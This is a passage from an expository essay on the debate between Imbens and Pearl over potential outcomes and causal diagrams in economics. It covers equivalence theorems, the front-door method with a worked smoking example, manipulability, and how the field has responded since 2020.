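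Ibeling and Icard, who work on computer science and philosophy at Stanford, give a more exact answer. They treat a Rubin model as a table of potential outcomes for each unit, with no general rule about how the entries relate to one another. They compare it with structural models that have exactly one solution under every intervention. A structural model can reproduce the table if and only if one can fill in all the missing potential outcomes while respecting two principles:

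- Composition: if a variable would have taken some value anyway, setting it to that value changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if setting a price of 4 leads to sales of 8 units, and setting sales at 8 leads to a price of 4, then sales are 8 when nobody sets either.

Consistency, the assumption that a treated person's recorded outcome is her Y(1), is a special case of composition. Weinberger describes a job programme that helps volunteers but might not help people forced to attend, because they resent it. Pearl would reject any model that predicts a benefit for them. Some users of potential outcomes would rather study the voluntary programme without taking a view on the compulsory one, and treat consistency as an assumption to check case by case.

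Ibeling and Icard's main theorem, which helps to explain such cases, is that every Rubin model, even one that violates the two principles, is a coarser description of some model that satisfies them. If 300 mg of aspirin cures a patient's headache and 600 mg doesn't, a table that labels both doses "aspirin" may record that the patient took aspirin and recovered, but would not have recovered if given aspirin. Separating the doses removes the contradiction. Pearl's claim of equivalence therefore holds for models that satisfy the two principles, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) likewise describes the frameworks as formally equivalent "under some common assumptions".

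The derivation of LATE also needs composition. Ibeling and Icard construct examples that satisfy exclusion and monotonicity, in which the ratio of the outcome difference to the take-up difference is always 1/2 but LATE can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. To rule out these examples, one must assume that setting tutoring alone gives the same score as setting both tutoring and the offer. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin introduced this assumption in 1996 as a matter of notation. It follows from exclusion and composition, and composition holds in every structural model of the kind Ibeling and Icard consider. So the best-known result economists have obtained with potential outcomes tacitly uses a principle that Pearl's models guarantee.

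Translating in the other direction can add unnecessary assumptions. Wang and colleagues prove that every structural model with independent unobserved factors implies a unique causal diagram, and every causal diagram comes from at least one such model. But such a model is much more restrictive than ignorability. In the hospital example, each patient has one severity, two potential treatments (one for each level of severity) and four potential recoveries (one for each combination of severity and treatment). The joint distribution of these seven binary quantities has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free parameters. Ignorability, applied to Y(0) and Y(1) separately, leaves 123 of them. Independent unobserved factors make severity, the potential treatments and the potential recoveries independent of one another, which leaves 1 + 3 + 15 = 19.

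The average effect requires none of the 104 extra restrictions. One is that the treatment a patient would get if his illness were severe is independent of whether he would recover if it were mild, which even a randomised experiment can't test. But the restrictions help with some harder questions, such as how much of a treatment's effect bypasses an intermediate variable.

In 2013, Thomas Richardson and James Robins, two of Wang's co-authors, devised the single-world intervention graph, which avoids these restrictions. It splits the treatment node into the treatment a person would naturally get and the treatment the researcher sets, and the variables affected by the second become potential outcomes. A reader can see from the graph whether X is independent of Y(x) given the covariates. Wang and colleagues use such a graph to correct Pearl, who had written that a certain diagram did not imply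 an independence of this kind.

### Supply and demand

In a competitive market, supply and demand determine price and quantity jointly. Suppose buyers want 12 − p units at price p, and sellers offer 2p units. The market settles at a price of 4, where buyers and sellers trade 8 units. With potential outcomes, a researcher can write down what each side would do at any other price. At a price of 5, buyers would want 7 units and sellers would offer 10. Imbens notes that in 1930 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen already distinguished between imaginable prices and the actual price.

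Imbens objects that a DAG, which can't contain loops, doesn't naturally represent such a market. Wang and colleagues point out that structural models can contain loops, but drawing arrows in both directions between price and quantity doesn't solve the problem. A structural model has one function for each variable. If the demand function determines quantity and the supply function determines price, do(p = 5) replaces the supply function and gives a quantity of 7. If the roles are reversed, do(p = 5) replaces the demand function and gives a quantity of 10. Both models have the same equilibrium, so the modeller must decide which side of the market the intervention leaves in place. Imbens also tried drawing the supply and demand functions as nodes, but nodes are supposed to be variables, and he doubts that the do-calculus would work on such a graph.

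In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie drew a market with two-way arrows but told readers not to "lose too much sleep over it". In his 2020 reply, Pearl argued that economists originally worked with functions relating observable variables, and that potential outcomes arrived late. The dispute is partly about words, because Tinbergen's demand function is both a structural function and a list of what buyers would purchase at each price. Pearl's argument leaves open Imbens's question about how to draw the market. Economists usually separate the supply and demand functions with instruments, such as a change in sellers' costs, which alters the price but not how much buyers want at any given price.

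### Alice's salary

Imbens found a hidden assumption in another example from *The Book of Why*. Alice has a high-school degree, six years of experience and a salary of $81,000, and Pearl and Mackenzie ask what she would earn with a college degree. They use linear equations, which could for instance be

experience = 8 − 4 × college + U₁

salary = 60,000 + 3,000 × experience + 15,000 × college + U₂

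where college is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for others. Alice's own data then imply that U₁ = −2 and U₂ = 3,000. Keeping these values and changing college to 1 gives her two years of experience and a salary of $84,000.

This assumes that Alice's unobserved factors are the same with and without college. Imbens sees little reason to believe it, because graduates do different jobs that reward different skills. If U₂ were −5,000 with a degree, Alice would earn $76,000 and be worse off. A randomised experiment couldn't show whether the assumption holds, because it would compare groups without showing whether the people who do well without college would also do well with it. Economists sometimes make the same assumption, but Imbens complains that Pearl and Mackenzie bundle it with linearity instead of stating it.

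A structural model can avoid the assumption by giving Alice a separate unobserved factor for each level of education. Wang and colleagues describe a general version of this method, which turns a system of potential outcomes into structural functions. With separate factors, however, Alice's current salary no longer determines what she would earn as a graduate. The arrows are the same in both versions of the model, so readers must check the equations to see which one they have.

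Pearl and Mackenzie use Alice's case to attack potential outcomes too. Judging whether education is ignorable means asking whether people with different potential salaries are equally likely to go to college, which they call "quite a cognitive nightmare". Imbens answers that economists have long modelled people as making this decision by comparing what they would earn with and without a degree, which is a strong reply, at least for economists.

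James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, whom Imbens lists among the few economists to have discussed graphical methods, find both frameworks inadequate. In *The Econometric Model for Causal Policy Analysis* (2022), they argue that potential outcomes leave out the equations that describe how people choose treatments and how unobserved factors affect the results. They also object that the do-calculus can't use assumptions about the form of those equations, though econometricians need such assumptions when they work with instruments. Their first criticism has less force against Imbens, who links potential outcomes to economic models of choice. The second is close to his own complaint about monotonicity, and Pearl could again reply that a structural model can include such assumptions even though the do-calculus doesn't use them.

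## Which causal questions are well posed, and whether diagrams help applied economics

Imbens and Pearl also disagree about which variables can be causes. Rubin and Imbens define potential outcomes in terms of a manipulation, real or at least imaginable, that would change the treatment. On this view a training programme is a cause, but race and sex are attributes of a person rather than causes. Holland's slogan for this view was "no causation without manipulation". Pearl allows do(x) for any variable in a model. In a 2022 interview, *Causal Inference: History, Perspectives, Adventures, and Unification*, he called the slogan a "hang-up" from the experimental setting in which statisticians first defined potential outcomes.

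### What it means to set obesity

People can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and each method may affect their health differently. Imbens asks what do(obesity = x) means if it doesn't specify the method. In a 2018 paper, *Does obesity shorten life? Or is it the Soda?*, Pearl accepted that the risk of death depends on the method, but argued that obesity itself still has a well-defined effect. He described do(obesity = x) as a "virtual intervention" in which nature sets obesity directly and leaves all other processes intact.

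Suppose that obesity itself adds 4 percentage points to a person's risk of dying within ten years. An exercise programme that ends the obesity also strengthens the heart, so it lowers the risk by 5 points in total. Surgery carries its own risks, so it lowers the risk of death by only 3.5 points. Pearl's expression refers to the 4 points, which is not the effect of either treatment. Imbens doesn't see why anyone would care about that number, since policymakers choose among actual programmes. He adds that researchers can't judge a study's assumptions until they know the treatment. Diet might be a confounder in a study of surgery, but in a study of nutritional advice it is part of how the treatment works.

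Pearl argued in a 2019 paper, *On the interpretation of do(x)*, and in the interview that such effects carry information about treatments people can use, can help to identify those treatments' effects, and can be tested indirectly. In the example, someone who knows the 4 points and the separate benefit to the heart can predict the 5 points, and a trial of exercise can test the prediction. But this works only if losing weight has the same effect however people lose it. If surgery removed more muscle than exercise does, the model would need separate variables for muscle and fat, just as the aspirin table needed separate doses. Pearl's definition gives do(obesity) a meaning within a model, but it can't show that a model with a single node for obesity is adequate.

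The dispute about manipulation is separate from the one about diagrams. Imbens points out that other researchers who use graphs, including Richardson and Robins, disagree with Pearl about manipulation.

Imbens traces his view to a PhD course he taught with Rubin in 1995, where the class discussed the "causal effect of child poverty". He and Rubin thought the question ill-posed because a government could end a child's poverty by moving the child to a richer family or by giving money to the parents, and nobody would expect the two to have the same results. The discussion led to a study of lottery winners, which Imbens, Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote published in 2001. The study has a clear treatment, but it answers a narrower question than the class's original one, because a windfall may not undo all the effects of poverty.

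In his 2020 reply, Pearl gave the counterexample of an equation for the damage done by earthquakes. He thought the founders of econometrics would have written it down without hesitation, while users of potential outcomes "would spend weeks debating" whether earthquakes have treatment assignments. This is a fair complaint against anyone who insists that a manipulation be practical, but Imbens accepts manipulations that are only theoretical, and a weaker earthquake is easy to imagine.

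Pearl and Imbens are closer on discrimination. Imbens finds the sentence "she did not get the position because she is a woman" unclear until someone names an intervention, such as hiding the candidate's sex from the people who decide. He cites a study of orchestras that held auditions behind a curtain, and an experiment that changed the names on job applications to alter employers' perception of race. Pearl starts from a court's definition of discrimination, which depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. He translates this into a direct effect of race. Both approaches focus on how the employer responds to race, and the experiment with names measures something close to that. They disagree about the total effect of race on a person's life, which Pearl's notation allows and Imbens considers less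 well defined. Rubin similarly described his early work on racial disparities as "inherently descriptive, not really causal" in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014).

### The exchanges of 2010 and 2014

Imbens's doubts about diagrams were mainly practical. In a 2010 commentary he wrote that the graphical approach had had "virtually no impact on practice in economics" after more than two decades. He thought Pearl blamed this on closed minds, and replied that economists had quickly adopted methods from Rubin and from the psychologist Donald Campbell because the benefits were transparent. *Methods*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, quotes the commentary. The blogger had recently been advised to look at graphical models again, but he found Imbens's message, which he summarised as "don't bother", "highly influential".

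In a 2014 survey of instrumental variables, Imbens wrote that he did not see graphs adding much in a problem with three variables. Pearl replied that October in a blog post, *Are economists smarter than epidemiologists?* He had compared typical problems in economics and epidemiology, found them "strikingly similar", and concluded that only culture could explain why epidemiologists used graphs and economists didn't. He asked whether economists kept to simple settings because they couldn't handle more variables without graphs, or avoided graphs so that nobody could examine their assumptions.

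Imbens replied in the comments that this questioned his integrity, and that he had once invited Pearl to present causal graphs to his graduate seminar at Harvard. He granted that there was "a strong case" for graphs in more complicated problems, but doubted that economists could defend all the missing arrows in such a graph. He asked for "persuasive real-world examples".

Pearl's most general argument was that diagrams make independence statements computationally easier to check. He cited proofs from 1990 that checking whether such a statement follows from a list of others is exponentially hard, whereas checking it on a graph takes only polynomial time. Imbens, however, was asking how to judge whether the assumptions are close to the truth.

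Imbens's example was Angrist's draft-lottery study. He found the exclusion restriction plausible for men who would have served whatever their lottery number, and for men kept out by a medical condition. He was less sure about men who would have stayed in education or moved to Canada to avoid the draft, because either could change their later earnings. Pearl pointed out that Imbens had just followed a chain of causes from the lottery number through emigration to earnings, which is a path in a graph. Imbens objected that the categories of always-taker and never-taker came from potential outcomes, and said he knew this because he was there.

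Imbens's reasoning used both. The categories told him which men to worry about, and the causal chain told him why.

Imbens left the discussion on 5 November. Two days later Pearl's collaborators Bryant Chen and Elias Bareinboim posted a better example for their side. They took a case from Imbens's survey, in which living near a training programme serves as an instrument for the effect of training on earnings. If the training takes place at work, people who live nearby may also spend more hours at the office, because they commute less. Whether to adjust for those hours depends on the rest of the story:

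| Do office hours affect earnings? | Does unmeasured efficiency affect both hours and earnings? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Adjust for hours |
| Yes | Yes | Neither choice works |
| No | Yes | Don't adjust for hours |

In the last row, hours are a collider between distance and efficiency, so adjusting for them connects the instrument to earnings. A rule against adjusting for anything the instrument affects would be correct for this row but wrong for the first. All three stories imply that training and hours are independent among people who live equally far away, so testing that independence can't distinguish them. The example supports Pearl's claim that somebody has to reason about a larger set of causes before reducing a problem to three variables. It is also hypothetical, which was Imbens's complaint.

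### The front-door method

Pearl's most distinctive offer to economists is the front-door method, which can identify an effect despite an unmeasured confounder and without an instrument. It uses a variable on the causal path. In Pearl's example from 1995, smoking X causes cancer Y only through tar deposits Z, and an unobserved gene U affects both smoking and cancer:

X → Z → Y, with X ← U → Y

The derivation has three steps:

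P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x)

P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The first line holds because nothing confounds smoking and tar. The second holds because adjusting for smoking blocks the only back-door path from tar to cancer, Z ← X ← U → Y. Here x′ ranges over smokers and non-smokers, weighted by their population shares. The third line can combine the two effects because smoking affects cancer only through tar.

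Suppose a study has followed 2,000 people, half of them smokers.

| | Tar | Cancer | No tar | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 800 | 240 (0.30) | 200 | 40 (0.20) |
| Non-smokers | 200 | 30 (0.15) | 800 | 40 (0.05) |

Cancer rates are 28% among smokers and 7% among non-smokers, a gap of 21 points. Smoking raises the share of people with tar from 20% to 80%, and tar raises the cancer rate by 10 points among both smokers and non-smokers. The formula gives a cancer rate of 20.5% if everyone smoked and 14.5% if nobody did, so the effect of smoking is 6 points. The method attributes the other 15 points to the gene, because smokers have that much more cancer than non-smokers with the same tar status.

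If there is no such gene and smoking also causes cancer by another route, the true effect is the full 21 points, and the table is the same. The statistician David Freedman raised this possibility, and Imbens lists it with several other objections. Freedman also thought the gene might affect tar deposits, and that nobody could measure tar accurately in living people. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth had written in 1995 that cases where one could confidently rule out an effect of U on Z were likely to be "exceptional". Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar and cancer.

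In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie did not contest Freedman's criticism of this example. Pearl wrote that he was "not a cancer specialist" and would defer to experts on whether the diagram was right. Imbens observed that Freedman was not a cancer specialist either, yet was willing to examine the assumptions. Imbens doubted that many credible examples remained to be found if nobody would defend the favourite one. Pearl's deference is reasonable for a theorem, which establishes only what follows from a diagram. It is harder to reconcile with the book's prediction that the method might become "a serious competitor to randomized controlled trials", because that depends on finding real cases in which the diagram is right.

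In 2020 Imbens knew of no application of the front-door criterion in economics. Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin had used a job-training programme as an illustration in 2018, with signing up as the treatment and enrolment as the intermediate variable, but they said the assumptions would not hold. In a 2020 draft of *The Paper of How*, Bellemare and Bloem complained that economists in particular had been "resistant" to the method. In a 2021 draft with Noah Wexler, they presented what they called the first application to observational data in which the assumptions plausibly hold.

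The published version, *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024), is about tipping on Uber and Lyft. The treatment is a passenger's decision to accept a shared ride, the intermediate variable is whether the passenger actually shares with a stranger, and the outcome is the tip. The unmeasured confounder is generosity, since people who accept sharing may already be less generous tippers. But whether another passenger turns up is largely a matter of chance, after adjusting for the fare and the time of the ride. Bellemare and colleagues find that most of the negative relationship between accepting a shared ride and tipping comes from differences between people who choose to share and those who don't.

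This partly answers Imbens, who had argued that researchers can randomise an instrument but that no design can guarantee an unconfounded intermediate variable. Matching passengers comes close to guaranteeing one. The other assumption is that accepting a shared ride doesn't change the tip of someone who then rides alone, once researchers adjust for the fare.

Other applications are scarce. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the method as "virtually absent in social sciences". *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) applies new estimators to Finnish data, with school grades as the treatment and later education as the intermediate variable. The method requires that no unmeasured trait, such as ambition, affects both grades and later education after adjustment for family income, an early test score, sex and age, which is hard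 to believe. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) also calls real applications limited but cites some recent ones in epidemiology, including one that uses the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the intermediate variable.

### Why economists did without diagrams

Imbens's 2020 review attributed the lack of interest more broadly to economists' reliance on a short list of research designs, each with known assumptions and statistical methods. In one of them, regression discontinuity, researchers compare people just above and just below a cut-off, such as a pass mark. When Bareinboim asked on Twitter how anyone could solve a problem with 100 variables without graphs, the economist Jason Abaluck replied that researchers should not draw conclusions from a 100-variable diagram. He said they should instead look for a design that reduces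 the problem to a familiar one.

Imbens also objects to the way Pearl separates causal questions from estimation. Pearl says in the interview that once researchers have a formula for the causal quantity, estimating it "is no longer causal" and can be done with standard statistics. Imbens replies that many statistical problems arise specifically from causal questions. For instance, an instrument may barely change the treatment, or the treated and untreated groups may hardly overlap.

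Imbens argued from history that good applications, rather than elegant theory, persuade economists to adopt a method. Psychologists developed regression discontinuity in the early 1960s, but economists almost ignored it until a few striking studies appeared around 2000. He wanted researchers who use graphs to produce similar applications, such as a new way to estimate the return to education, which economists had already estimated using twins, quarter of birth and distance to college. But the same history weakens his case, because if economists could overlook a useful method for four decades, their neglect of diagrams is poor evidence that diagrams aren't useful.

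Pearl admitted "much truth" in the point about missing applications, but he blamed those who had warned economists that graphs were "deceptive" and "confusing". He compared economists without graphs to help them tell good controls from bad to a Phoenician fleet in leaky boats without a compass. He called on Imbens, then editor of *Econometrica*, to invite a survey of graphical methods. He also claimed that no paper in the econometric literature had acknowledged structural causal models as an alternative or complement to potential outcomes. That was an exaggeration, because his own references include an article he had published in *Econometric Theory* in 2015.

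Pearl's comparison with epidemiology is stronger. He says that diagrams became a "second language" there, partly because of a 1999 paper he wrote with Sander Greenland and Robins, and Imbens agrees that the approach caught on. This shows that applied researchers can use diagrams routinely, including in observational studies with many possible confounders, but not that their conclusions became more accurate. Pearl remarked that nobody could objectively verify the results of economists' natural experiments, and the same is true of epidemiologists' observational studies.

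### Positions since the 2020 exchange

In September 2021 Rubin gave a talk called "Clutter-Free Causal Inference". In his abstract, in NISS's *Distinguished Theme Seminar Series 2021*, he described potential outcomes as the formalisation "least cluttered with extraneous ideas and notation". He accepted that clutter may sometimes help communication but advised against it in basic definitions. The abstract doesn't mention diagrams, though its argument would count against including them in the definition of a causal effect.

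In October 2022 the journal *Observational Studies* published interviews with Heckman, Pearl, Robins and Rubin. Ian Shrier, whose letter had started the argument over M-bias, had interviewed Pearl in June 2019, before the exchange with Imbens. Pearl said that econometricians still treated graphs as taboo. He attributed the preference for potential outcomes to resistance to a new language, conformity and "allegiance to tightly guarded communities". In an introduction dated October 2022, he wrote that he had "fundamental disagreements" with the other three.

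Teaching has changed somewhat. *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, a widely used 2008 textbook by Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, contains no causal diagrams, but Scott Cunningham's *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, which circulated as a manuscript in 2018, discusses them. *Lecture 1* of Goldsmith-Pinkham's (2024) notes for a PhD course introduces diagrams alongside potential outcomes and structural equations. He calls them "much less common in economics" than in epidemiology or computer science but "extremely useful in some settings", especially for adjustment and colliders. He thinks the once "ornery" debate has subsided. These are one economist's impressions rather than a count of papers that use diagrams.

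Statisticians have also tried to work out when each approach is easier to use. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, consider how harvesting some trees affects the growth of a forest. The volumes of neighbouring trees are associated but do not cause one another, and in their simulated version no DAG can reproduce the pattern of association. A researcher using potential outcomes can adjust for all the volumes without explaining how they are related, though one using diagrams can get the same answer by putting the volumes into a single node. Gorbach and colleagues find diagrams more helpful for M-bias and for complicated front-door structures, where the relationships among the other variables determine what to adjust for.

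Imbens returned to the subject in August 2025 as one of six authors of *Challenges in Statistics*. They present potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs as three closely related languages, and write that each can be more precise or convenient "depending on the setting". They describe graphs as an intuitive way to encode assumptions and derive their implications. They also mention recent proposals for showing monotonicity on a diagram, such as putting a plus sign on an arrow. In 2020 Imbens had not found such attempts "particularly illuminating". The tone is warmer than in his review, but the paper has five other authors and doesn't withdraw his earlier judgement about economics. They thank Pearl for comments but don't indicate whether he agreed with the paper.
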